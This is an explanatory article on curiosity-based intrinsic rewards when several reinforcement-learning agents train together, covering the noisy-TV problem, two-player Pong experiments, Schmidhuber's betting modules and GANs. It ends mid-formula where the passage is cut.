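# Mutual escalation when intrinsically motivated agents train against each other

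## Curiosity rewards, and what changes when a second learner arrives

In machine learning, intrinsic motivation means rewarding a program for something it measures in its own experience, such as how new or surprising a situation is, rather than for success at a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber first gave the idea a computational form around 1991. Most methods since then were designed for a single agent, a program that observes, acts and learns, in an environment that does not learn. When several such agents train in one environment, each is part of what the others find new. They may push each other towards ever harder behaviour, settle into a routine that keeps everyone's reward high but produces nothing useful, or run out of novelty. The outcome depends largely on the formula for the reward and on whose surprise it includes.

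Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent sees some or all of the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) writes this objective as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

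An extrinsic reward is one that the designer defines for a task, such as points in a game or +1 for reaching the exit of a maze. Extrinsic rewards are often rare. An agent that moves at random in a large maze may never reach the exit, in which case it gets no evidence that one action is better than another. An intrinsic reward helps because the agent can compute it at every step. Designers usually add the two, rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ, where β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this weight can shrink as training goes on. Some experiments drop the extrinsic reward and train the agent on the intrinsic reward alone.

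### The main intrinsic rewards

The simplest scheme counts visits. After n(s) visits to state s, the agent earns a bonus of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s), two forms that *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) takes from earlier work. The hundredth visit earns 0.01 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof that a bonus no larger than a constant times 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. Plain counting also fails when the states are camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. The same paper therefore uses pseudo-counts, which a statistical model derives from how closely a new image resembles the old ones. Count bonuses reward an agent for spreading its visits, and so for high state entropy, a measure of how evenly those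 visits cover the possible states.

Prediction-error curiosity requires a forecaster, a model that learns alongside the policy to predict what the agent will observe next. The agent earns the forecaster's error. In Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a separate paper by an overlapping team, the formula is

rₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the current observation, aₜ the action, and φ a function that boils the raw pixels of the next observation down to a shorter list of features. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An event to which the forecaster gave probability 0.9 is worth 0.105 nats when it happens, an event to which it gave 0.1 is worth 2.303, and a certainty is worth nothing. In practice the team used the squared distance between predicted and actual features, which amounts to the same thing if the forecast is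 a bell curve of fixed width. Agents with this reward and no access to the score still collected more points than randomly acting agents in three quarters of 48 Atari games, at least with the better of two sets of features. (The study also includes a game of Pong with curiosity on both sides.)

Random network distillation measures novelty with a prediction task that doesn't involve predicting the future. A neural network f with random, frozen weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers, and the agent receives the error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² as a reward. The error is small for observations similar to those the agent has seen often and large for unfamiliar ones, so the reward works somewhat like a visit-count bonus for images. Burda and colleagues, who introduced the method, tested it on Montezuma's Revenge,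 an Atari game in which a player must do many things right before scoring. Without using the game score, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) has since used the method in multi-agent training, adding the same bonus to the environment's reward.

A forecaster can be wrong for several reasons, and the random-network paper separates them: too little data, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model too limited for its job, or an optimiser that failed to find the best fit. Only the lack of data is a sign of novelty. Learning progress is an attempt to isolate it. The agent earns the improvement of its forecasts and not their error. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the classic version as

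rₜ = log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θₜ) − log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θₜ₋₁),

where θₜ₋₁ stands for the forecaster before it has learned from the new state sₜ and θₜ for the forecaster afterwards. If the update made the state easier to predict, the difference is positive. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the change of reward as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

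*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reverses the sign and rewards an agent for *avoiding* surprise: rₜ = log p(sₜ), where p is a model of the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. In a quiet environment this may well teach the agent to do nothing, but *SMiRL* focuses on environments that generate disorder by themselves. In Tetris, the blocks keep falling whatever the player does, and the board stays familiar only if the player keeps clearing rows. With this reward alone, agents learned to play Tetris, to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. *SMiRL* lists other agents among the sources of constant unexpected events, so a second learner could turn a quiet environment into one where minimising surprise takes skill.

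### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a room contains a television showing static. No amount of training will let a model predict the next frame, so its error stays high, and an agent rewarded for prediction error does best by standing in front of the screen. This attraction to unlearnable randomness is called the noisy-TV problem. The random-network paper points out that flipping a coin would have the same effect.

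Elmoznino and colleagues prove the point for a forecaster that makes ideal use of everything it has seen. Write h for the history so far and θ now for the unknown rules of the environment. Then

E[−log p(sₜ | h)] = I(sₜ; θ | h) + H(sₜ | h, θ).

The left side is the expected surprise. The first term on the right is information gain, the amount that the new state reveals about the rules, and it shrinks as the agent learns them. The second is the randomness that would remain even for someone who knew the rules exactly, so learning does not reduce it. An agent with a perfect forecaster therefore keeps receiving the second term forever. Burda and colleagues had made the same observation in the large-scale study, and added that the environment need not be truly random. A weak learning algorithm, a model that is too small or a restricted view of the scene has the same effect, because the agent cannot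 tell randomness from patterns it is unable to learn.

They had seen no sign of the problem in their games, so they built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees to either side, or do nothing. It earned +1 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. With this extrinsic reward alone, no agent found the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television into the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but in runs that went on long enough, the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. The experiment shows that the trap described in the thought experiment can occur and that an extrinsic reward can eventually pull an agent out of it, but a single purpose-built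 maze cannot show how common such traps are elsewhere.

The team tried two sets of features in the maze, one from a random network and one from a network trained to predict which action the agent had just taken. The prediction task favours whatever the agent can affect, so it should filter out static on a distant screen. The filter fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent's own actions then cause the static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also stresses this weakness.

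Noise disrupts learning-progress rewards less, because an agent's predictions of an unlearnable screen don't improve. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, with and without an action that replaced the true observation with random numbers. Their learning-progress agent covered 77% of the state space without the noise and 67% with it. Coverage for curiosity based on the action-guessing features fell from 91% to 13%. For random network distillation it fell from 46% to 28%, presumably because every random observation is an unfamiliar input. Without noise, however, four of the six rival methods covered more ground than learning progress. These are averages over five runs, and Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

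### What a second learner changes

These formulas do not have to change when another learning agent enters the environment. The standard mathematical model is the Markov game, in which the next state depends on the actions of all agents and each agent has its own reward function. In independent learning, the most direct way to train them, each agent treats the others as part of the environment. A curious agent then forecasts its partner as it would a ball or a door. Researchers call the training self-play when the partner is a copy of the agent or another learner that trains alongside it.

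Unlike a door, a partner keeps learning, so a forecast of its behaviour that was accurate yesterday may be wrong today, even though the rules of the environment haven't changed. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this problem, which is called non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also uses the term "moving target problem". Because all the agents adapt at once, each can enter what *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as an "endless cycle of adapting to other agents". This literature mostly treats the cycle as a nuisance, because standard algorithms assume that past experience is a guide to the future. For a curious agent, the cycle is also a source of reward, because a partner that keeps changing can go on producing forecast errors after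 the agent has learned how a door works.

A curious agent's reward for a given event falls as its forecaster learns to predict that event, so the reward changes during training even when the agent is alone. When two curious agents train together, two policies and two forecasters change at once, and a change in any one of them alters what the other three have to learn.

Unlike a noisy television, a changing partner can give a curious agent something to learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that this kind of non-stationarity comes from a structured learning process rather than anything like white noise. Pan, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Wonder Wins Ways*, add that a peer's unexpected behaviour can carry information about how a task works, and that curiosity methods often overlook it because they treat all surprises alike. Their agents infer what the others intend and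 use that to decide which surprises deserve attention. The caveat from the maze study still applies, though, because a forecaster can't tell an orderly strategy from noise if the strategy is too complicated for it to predict.

The biggest difference between a partner and a television is that a partner can adjust its behaviour to the agent observing it. If the partner's reward depends on that agent's surprise, training will shape the partner's behaviour to raise or lower that surprise.

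### Whose surprise earns the reward

Call the agents A and B. A designer has roughly four options.

Each agent can be rewarded for its own surprise, measured as the error of its own forecaster. Copying a single-agent method unchanged into a shared environment produces this arrangement.

All agents can instead receive the same novelty reward, computed for the whole group. In an example from Hao and colleagues, agent A has explored one of two small rooms and agent B the other. Under private novelty, each agent still has a reason to visit its partner's room, which is new to it, even though the group learns nothing from the trip. Under shared novelty, the trip earns nothing, but then neither agent can tell how much of the group's novelty came from its own actions.

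Alternatively, A can be rewarded for surprising *B*. If B loses whatever A gains, the reward is zero-sum. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a related reward, based on influence. Agent k receives α·eᵏ + β·cᵏ, where eᵏ is its extrinsic reward, cᵏ measures how far its action changed what another agent did, and α and β are weights. Influence can be total without causing any surprise. If a partner copies every move, anyone who has seen the move can predict the copy. Rewards based on control over future states also require choosing whose control to maximise. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents behave selfishly or altruistically depending on that choice.

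Finally, the designer can leave out the novelty reward and have the agents compete or cooperate only for an extrinsic reward. This serves as a control condition. If agents escalate without a curiosity reward, curiosity may contribute little to escalation among curious agents.

### A worked example with two moves

In every round A and B each choose 0 or 1, at the same moment. A plays 1 with frequency p and B plays 1 with frequency q. Each agent has a forecaster that has watched long enough to learn the other's frequencies exactly. The average surprise of a forecaster watching a player with frequency p is

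H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose B plays 1 in nine rounds out of ten, and A's forecaster gives that move probability 0.9. A receives 0.105 nats when B plays 1 and 2.303 nats when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats per round. If B flips a fair coin instead, A receives ln 2 = 0.693 nats every round. No other frequency gives A a higher average, because the slope of H at p is ln((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at one half.

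A's surprise is thus H(q), and B's is H(p). Each agent controls the other's surprise but not its own. The table gives A's reward per round under different rules.

| What A earns | Formula | Both play 1 nine times in ten | A flips a coin, B does not | Both flip coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own surprise | H(q) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Both surprises, shared | H(p) + H(q) | 0.650 | 1.018 | 1.386 |
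| B's surprise minus its own (zero-sum) | H(p) − H(q) | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Its own learning progress | change in forecast error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each agent is rewarded for its own surprise, A's reward does not depend on its own frequency p. A would earn more if B chose by coin flip, but A cannot make B do so. A therefore has no reason to change its play, and neither does B. Each can keep choosing the same action nine times in ten indefinitely.

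That changes as soon as A's move influences B's next one. Suppose B flips a coin after seeing A play 0, but plays 1 nine times in ten after seeing A play 1, and A's forecaster has learned this pattern. A now earns 0.693 on average after playing 0 and 0.325 after playing 1, so it learns to play 0 every time, which keeps B's moves as unpredictable as possible.

The shared reward does depend on p. If A switches from making one move nine times in ten to flipping a fair coin, its reward rises from 0.650 to 1.018. B has the same incentive, so both end up flipping coins, which earns both of them the most. Under the zero-sum reward, A gains 0.368 from the same switch, but B responds in kind, and both again end up flipping coins, with neither ahead. Someone who recorded only the moves would see two streams of random digits in either case, so telling collusion from competition requires knowing the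 rewards or running an experiment that changes them.

Competition can lead to random play even without curiosity rewards. In matching pennies, A wins if the moves match and B wins if they differ. If either player favors one move, the opponent can exploit that, so the only stable strategy is for both to choose by a fair coin flip.

The figures in the table assume that the forecasters have caught up, but during training they lag. Suppose B's forecaster still expects 1 with probability 0.9, and A's reward is B's surprise. A does best to play 0 every time, which earns 2.303 nats a round, compared with 1.204 for flipping a coin. Once the forecaster has adjusted, steady zeros earn nothing, and A does best to switch back to 1. The pair may cycle like this for some time before it settles on coin-flipping, if it settles at all.

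A reward for learning progress, by contrast, falls to zero once the forecaster has adapted to its partner. A forecaster that starts out undecided and then watches a player who chooses one move nine times in ten reduces its average error from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, an improvement of 0.368. If the player then switches to a fair coin, the error jumps to 1.204 and falls back to 0.693 as the forecaster adapts. That yields another 0.511 nats of improvement, after which the reward is zero again. The reward continues only if the partner keeps changing in ways the forecaster can follow, and there are few such changes in a game with two moves.

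### Escalation, collusion and autocurricula

Mutual escalation is a process in which each learner's adaptation makes the others' situation harder or more complex, and they adapt in turn. If A gets better and B does not respond, that is ordinary learning by A. The two-move game has little room for escalation, since surprise cannot rise above ln 2 and a player can reach that limit at once by flipping a fair coin. With k moves the limit is ln k, which a player can reach by rolling a fair k-sided die. Playing randomly is the easiest way to be unpredictable, so a rising surprise score is poor evidence that anyone's behaviour has become more complex.

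Tacit collusion means that separate learners settle, without any agreement, into behaviour that raises all their rewards and defeats the designer's purpose. The coin-flippers with the shared reward fit this definition if the designer was hoping for exploration, but the zero-sum pair does not, because neither agent gains. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a purer case, in which agents earn reward for control over what they observe next. Two agents take turns sending each other symbols, and each answers the other by a fixed rule. An agent that picks its symbols at random then has complete control over a varied stream of replies. With an alphabet of 26 letters, it earns ln 26, or about 3.26 nats, per exchange, which is the maximum for this reward, even though the conversation achieves nothing. Belikov also suggests that agents that like to manipulate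 controllable objects might divide the objects between them and avoid interfering with each other, although other agents can just as easily disrupt such habits by getting in the way. These are thought experiments and have not been tested in training runs.

An autocurriculum, a term from a theory by Leibo and colleagues, is a sequence of new challenges that learners create for each other by adapting. The definition doesn't require the challenges to get harder, although the word "curriculum" suggests that they do. When A shifts from ones to zeros and back while B's forecaster tries to keep up, each shift gives the forecaster a new problem that is no harder than the last.

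## Two-player Pong with curiosity on both sides

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. Each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen and concedes a point by letting the ball past, and the game ends when one player has 21 points. Burda and colleagues had found that curious agents could learn several Atari games without seeing the score, but in games like Pong the opponent was a fixed program. They wondered how much of the agents' skill came from that opponent, so they ran two-player Pong with prediction-error curiosity on both sides.

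Scoring points gave the agents no reward, because *wrappers.py*, a file in the team's released code, replaces the game's reward with zero at every step. The policy received the four most recent screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chose a new action every fourth frame. The team also removed the signal that normally marks the end of a game, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score well without any information about points. Without the signal, an agent's estimate of future reward continues into the next game, and the end of a game matters to the agent only if what follows is dull.

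The score was not a meaningful measure here, so the researchers plotted the mean length of an episode, which is one full game. Episodes grew longer during training until they were too long for the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to actions. At that point, the curve jumped suddenly and the policy broke down. The rest of the curve is the result of this software fault. By the study's default, each curve averages three training runs.

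The flickering background is also an example of the noisy-TV problem, because the next colour is unpredictable. Once the agent had encountered the flicker, curiosity could have drawn it back for reasons unrelated to Pong. Burda and colleagues say only that the flicker wrecked the policy, and it is unclear from the curve alone whether it also attracted the agent.

Episode length is a rough measure of rally length. A game that ends 21–0 contains 21 rallies and one that ends 21–20 contains 41, so an evenly matched game can last almost twice as long as a one-sided game even if its rallies are no longer. Episode length also includes time spent waiting for serves. Burda and colleagues inferred the longer rallies from episode length, but they have other evidence. They released videos of the agents in all their environments, and in a later OpenAI blog post, *Reinforcement learning with prediction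 based rewards*, two of the researchers wrote that the agent had learned to keep the ball in play.

### Why a long rally may pay

When one side misses, play returns to a starting position that the forecaster has seen thousands of times, so its error there is small. While the ball is moving, the next screen depends on where the ball meets the paddle and how fast it is travelling, and the ball speeds up during a long exchange. Early in training the players seldom hit the ball, so the forecaster has few examples of what happens later in a rally and its error there is larger. The policy receives that error as reward, so it learns to return the ball. As short rallies become common, the forecaster learns to predict them too, and then only longer rallies reach less familiar positions.

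Burda and colleagues similarly suggest that their Atari agents in general avoided dying because death returned them to a part of the game they could already predict. For Pong, this explanation remains an inference because the team did not publish the reward at different stages of a rally.

A rally can also keep producing reward after it has stopped offering anything new, so growing rallies are weak evidence that the agent is still discovering things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of play yields 1 unit of surprise, each step of the restart yields 0.2, and a restart takes 40 steps. The agent then averages (40 + 8)/80 = 0.6 units per step with 40-step rallies and (360 + 8)/400 = 0.92 with 360-step rallies. Longer rallies raise the average as long as play is harder to predict than the restart, which could remain true indefinitely if the forecaster is slightly too weak to track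 a fast ball.

### One controller with two paddles

Some press coverage presented the result as two players giving up competition. Next Nature's *Give AI curiosity* (2018) described two curious bots that "forewent the match" when researchers pitted them against each other, which sounds like tacit collusion.

The two sides were barely separate learners, though. They shared the early layers of one neural network, and each action combined a move for both players. In the released code, each paddle has six options (five buttons or none), and *wrappers.py* combines them into 36 pairs, from which one policy picks a pair at each step. The forecaster, in *dynamics.py*, takes in the screen and the chosen pair and produces a single error, so both paddles share one curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues also write of "the agent" playing both sides. The setup is close to a single controller moving both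 paddles, which would have no other agent to collude with.

The design also removed the main thing that a second learner would have added. The forecaster knew both moves before it made its prediction, so a choice by either paddle could not surprise it. A separate forecaster for the left player would know that player's own action, a¹, but would have to guess the other player's, a². If it made ideal use of its data, its average surprise would be higher by

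I(φ(xₜ₊₁); a²ₜ | xₜ, a¹ₜ),

the amount that the next screen reveals about the other player's move. With six options this can reach at most ln 6, or about 1.79 nats per step. In the shared set-up it is zero.

Long rallies don't seem to need a second curious player either, as long as the first can return the ball. In single-player Pong, against the game's built-in program, Burda and colleagues saw episodes lengthen while the score levelled off, and concluded that the agent was maximising bounces of the ball. OpenAI likewise describes this agent as trying to prolong the game rather than win. The built-in program does not learn and has no curiosity, so it could not have tacitly agreed to keep rallies going.

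The researchers had removed the reward for winning, and they list rallying among the useful behaviours that curiosity produced, so the rallies did not conflict with their aims.

To test for collusion, a researcher would need two policies and two forecasters, each with its own reward and neither with advance knowledge of the other's move. Longer rallies in several such runs would show that separate curious learners can sustain them, but a player that prolongs rallies against *any* opponent may only be following its own reward. A better test would add a small extrinsic reward for scoring, so that a player loses reward by holding back, and then replace one partner with a player that tries to win. If the remaining player gave up easy points only when its partner did the same, collusion would be a reasonable description.

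With mutual escalation, shots would instead become faster or steeper, returns would improve in response, and the players would do better against opponents they had never met. Episode length is not evidence of any of this, because a soft rally can last as long as a hard-fought one.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with two separate curious learners, and Burda and colleagues have archived their code. The experiment would be easier to set up now, since PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, includes a two-player Pong with separate actions and rewards. *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* found that independent algorithms could learn robust policies in Pong using the game's own reward, even when the players shared a network's parameters, provided that each received an indicator of which player it was.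 Sharing layers therefore does not rule out a real contest, and the joint action and single reward are the greater obstacles in the curiosity experiment.

### Separate learners and a changing reward for scoring

The nearest comparison is an older study without curiosity, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015). Each paddle had its own Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of every available action. Each network saw the whole screen and could move up, move down, stay still or fire, which serves the ball. The two networks interacted only through the game.

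A player always received −1 for conceding a point. The researchers varied ρ, the reward for scoring, from +1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which punishes both players equally whenever the ball is lost. They trained the players for 50 rounds of 250,000 steps at each setting, then had them play ten test games. The table gives the averages and, for rally length, the spread across games.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before a serve |
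|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies stay below eight hits at seven of the nine settings, then jump to the hundreds at the two lowest rewards. At those two settings, both players sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball horizontally back and forth, which could keep it in play indefinitely. The edge helped because the players still made occasional random moves, which can knock a paddle there off course in only one direction. The spread in rally length is very large because the players did not settle into this routine in every exchange. It covers only variation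 between test games, so it gives little indication of how a second training run at the same setting would turn out.

This is closer to a test of collusion than the curiosity experiment is, because each player was maximising its own reward. Two equally good players each average (ρ − 1)/2 per point, which is negative for every ρ below 1. An endless rally earns both players zero, which is better at eight of the nine settings, but they found it at only two.

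For positive ρ, players have an obvious reason to end the rally, because scoring earns more than continuing. At −0.25 and −0.5 scoring is penalized too, yet rallies still averaged only five or six hits. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the study. A player that expects someone to miss soon does better to make the other side miss, since at ρ = −0.5 it then loses 0.5 instead of 1. Keeping the ball in play is the best policy only for players skilled enough to do it. Separate learners can thus miss a pattern that would benefit both of them, even in a game as simple as Pong. "Collusion" is the wrong word for the long rallies at ρ = −1, where the players learned this pattern most fully, because the designers wanted long rallies.

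The players also avoided losing points by not serving. When ρ was zero or negative, a new exchange could bring no positive reward, so the player due to serve never chose to fire, and the game resumed only when a random action was a serve. In testing, 1% of actions were random and one in four of those was a serve, which gives an average wait of 400 frames, close to most of the figures in the table. If the purpose was to have the agents play, not serving fits the definition of tacit collusion better than the rallies do. PettingZoo's version of Pong discourages it by deducting one point of reward from a player who waits more than two seconds to serve.

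A curious agent would have little reason to stall, because a motionless screen is easy to predict. But stalling and rallying both lengthen an episode, so counting paddle hits, as Tampuu and colleagues did, would help anyone repeating the curiosity experiment tell them apart. Counting wall bounces would help too. In that study, wall bounces per paddle hit fell almost to zero in the cooperative games and stayed near one in the fully competitive games, where players kept sending the ball at an angle.

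The competitive players were skilled despite their short rallies. In the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues compared a player trained against another learner with one trained against Pong's built-in program. The player from the two-learner game was worse at first, since neither side knew how to play, but after 50 rounds it beat its rival by an average of 21 to 2. The researchers then tested both players against four versions of a hand-written program that follows the ball. The player trained against another learner beat three of them and lost to the quickest by an average of 1.3 points, while the player trained against the built-in program lost to all four. It had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in program, which does not correct its mistakes. An opponent that learns can correct such a weakness, which forces the first player to find a more general strategy. These results suggest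 that mutual adaptation can build skill without a curiosity reward, although they come from a single game and the researchers did not track whether each improvement by one player led the other to improve.

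## Learners paid for surprising each other: betting modules and Adversarial Surprise

The competitive Pong players competed for points. A designer can also reward surprise, so that one learner gains what the other loses. In the two-move game, this zero-sum rule led both players to choose between the moves at random with equal odds. Schmidhuber's betting system, from the late 1990s, and Adversarial Surprise, from 2021, both reward learners for surprising each other but are designed to avoid rewarding randomness.

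### Betting on the outcome of a program

In Schmidhuber's first curiosity scheme, from 1990, a forecaster had to predict every detail of the next observation, down to the pixels. The betting system, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1997–2002, allows narrower questions. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) gives the example of asking whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 when a program reaches its stop instruction.

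*Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a single agent with two modules, called the left brain and the right brain. Each module has adjustable probabilities for choosing the next instruction of a program, and both influence the resulting program. The program may act on the environment or only on the agent's memory, and it ends by computing a yes or a no. Before it runs, the modules can bet on the answer. If they bet on different answers and both accept the terms, the system runs the program and the loser pays the stake to the winner. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the betting money "essentially played the role of the intrinsic reward".

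Suppose two modules bet on whether a program will leave a 5 in cell 15, with a stake of 1. The left module gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the right module gives it 0.2. By their own estimates, the left module's expected gain from betting on yes is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the right module's from betting on no is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so both accept. These estimates can't both be right, because the modules' gains must add up to zero. When the program runs, it leaves a 5 in cell 15, so the left module gains 1 and the right module loses 1.

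Now let the right module learn gradually, closing a fifth of the gap between its estimate and 1 after every loss.

| Round | Right module's probability of "yes" | Its expected gain from betting on "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | Left module wins 1 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.280 | Left module wins 1 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.024 | Left module wins 1 |
| 4 | 0.590 | −0.181 | No bet |

The left module has earned 3 from this question and will earn nothing more, because both modules now favour the same answer. To earn again, it has to find a program about which the right module is still confidently wrong. The right module has the same incentive to find a program whose result the left module confidently predicts wrongly. If the system instead learns by copying the winner onto the loser, the earnings from a question stop after a single bet.

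Once both modules have learned that a program's coin flip has even odds, neither can expect to gain by betting on it. Schmidhuber also describes deducting a little reward from both modules for every step of computation. At 0.01 per step, each module loses 0.30 on a 30-step program, so a bet on a coin flip loses reward on average. The same deduction would have led the right module to refuse the second bet in the table, where it expected to gain only 0.28. The actual modules learned from reward which instructions to favour instead of calculating expected gains, but they should make similar choices if they learn well.

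One module's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both profit from the same bet, which leaves little room for tacit collusion. They could still collude by refusing every bet, because the penalty for computation slightly lowers their combined reward whenever they run a program.

### Questions that get longer

In one example from Schmidhuber's simulations, the bets helped the agent collect extrinsic reward faster. His explanation is that an agent that understands its environment better can solve some problems sooner. However, the faster reward does not show whether the questions became harder as the modules learned.

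Herrmann and colleagues tracked this in a simpler descendant of the system. A controller network proposes experiments, and a model network predicts their yes-or-no results. The model is trained to reduce its prediction error, and the controller is rewarded by the amount of that error. In the first test, each experiment steered an agent across a plane with a fixed field of forces. The agent received a reward of −0.1 for each step and 100 for reaching a goal, but the controller's training signal contained no information about where the goal was.

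Over 30 training runs, the controller's experiments reached the goal more often per step than random experiments did. Without the curiosity reward, the agent usually failed to reach the goal. The controller's experiments were also shorter, averaging 22.9 steps against 50 for the random ones. Herrmann and colleagues therefore tried random experiments averaging 20 steps. These did about as well as the longer random ones, so length does not explain the difference.

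The controller's experiments grew longer during training, even though each step reduced its reward. Herrmann and colleagues think that it was running out of short experiments with results the model could not predict. The model became more accurate on the controller's new experiments relative to random ones, which supports this explanation. The model learned and the controller responded with longer experiments, which is part of what mutual escalation requires. But the model was improving faster than the controller, and a longer experiment isn't necessarily more complex.

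In the second test, the experiments were small neural networks that ran without any environment. The controller was rewarded for information gain, measured by how much the model's predictions changed after it learned from the new result. Across 20 runs, this reward fell steadily after a short initial phase. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because one more example changes a model less when it has already trained on many. Still, the controller did not find new kinds of questions fast enough to keep its reward up. The experiments again became slightly longer, this time with no penalty for length.

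### The dispute over generative adversarial networks

The best-known descendants of these contests may be generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images or other data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's output from real examples. Schmidhuber argues that GANs are a special case of his 1990 scheme, in which a controller is rewarded for the prediction errors of a world model that is learning to predict the effects of the controller's actions.

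To get from the 1990 scheme to a GAN, he limits the controller to one action per trial and gives it no input from the environment, only internal randomness. Its action is an image x. In a fixed share of trials, the environment replaces x with a real image from a training set. It then returns 1 if the image belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't, and the world model tries to predict this answer. If D(x) is the probability that the model gives to 1, and real and generated images are equally common, its average surprise is half of

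−E[ln D(x)] over real images − E[ln(1 − D(x))] over generated images.

The model learns to lower this quantity, and the controller learns to raise it. The controller can affect only the second term, which grows as the model assigns generated images a higher probability of being real. Apart from the sign, this is the objective of the original GAN. If the generated images become indistinguishable from real ones, the model's best output is D(x) = 1/2, and its average surprise is then ln 2, as it was for a forecaster watching a coin-flipper.

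A GAN labels images by their origin, so an exact copy of a training image counts as generated, whereas Schmidhuber's environment would return 1 for the copy. Exact copies of large images should be rare enough that this difference matters little in practice.

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues had compared GANs with a different method, predictability minimization, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991. In that method, an encoder turns data into a list of numbers, and a predictor tries to guess each number from the others. The encoder learns to make the guesses fail, so that the numbers become independent. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that this was not a contest over a single value that one side maximises and the other minimises. They also described it as an addition to some other training task, whereas in a GAN the competition is enough by itself. Schmidhuber replies that his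 experiments included training with no other task. He also quotes a 1996 paper in which the two sides push essentially the same function in opposite directions, which supports him on the narrow point of whether they compete over a single value. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to his claim about the 1990 scheme.

Apart from the mismatch over copies, the formal argument looks sound, but it doesn't settle how much credit the 1990 scheme deserves, because a general scheme has many special cases and somebody still has to discover which of them work. GANs are also an easy case for a curious agent because, as Schmidhuber points out, the environment's response to any given image is fixed, so the noisy-TV problem does not arise. Success with GANs also doesn't guarantee that two curious learners will converge. Researchers have proved that GAN training can converge when the two networks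 learn at suitably different speeds, but Schmidhuber notes that the proofs cover only locally stable outcomes, which may not be the best ones.

### Two policies that take turns

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, divide one agent between two policies. The Explore policy moves the agent for a number of steps, then the Control policy takes over from wherever Explore has left it. They alternate until the episode ends. Control earns the *SMiRL* reward, log p(oₜ), where oₜ is an observation and p is a statistical model of the observations so far in the episode. Explore earns the negative of Control's total. The full objective is

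max over Explore, min over Control, of E[Σ −log p(oₜ)],

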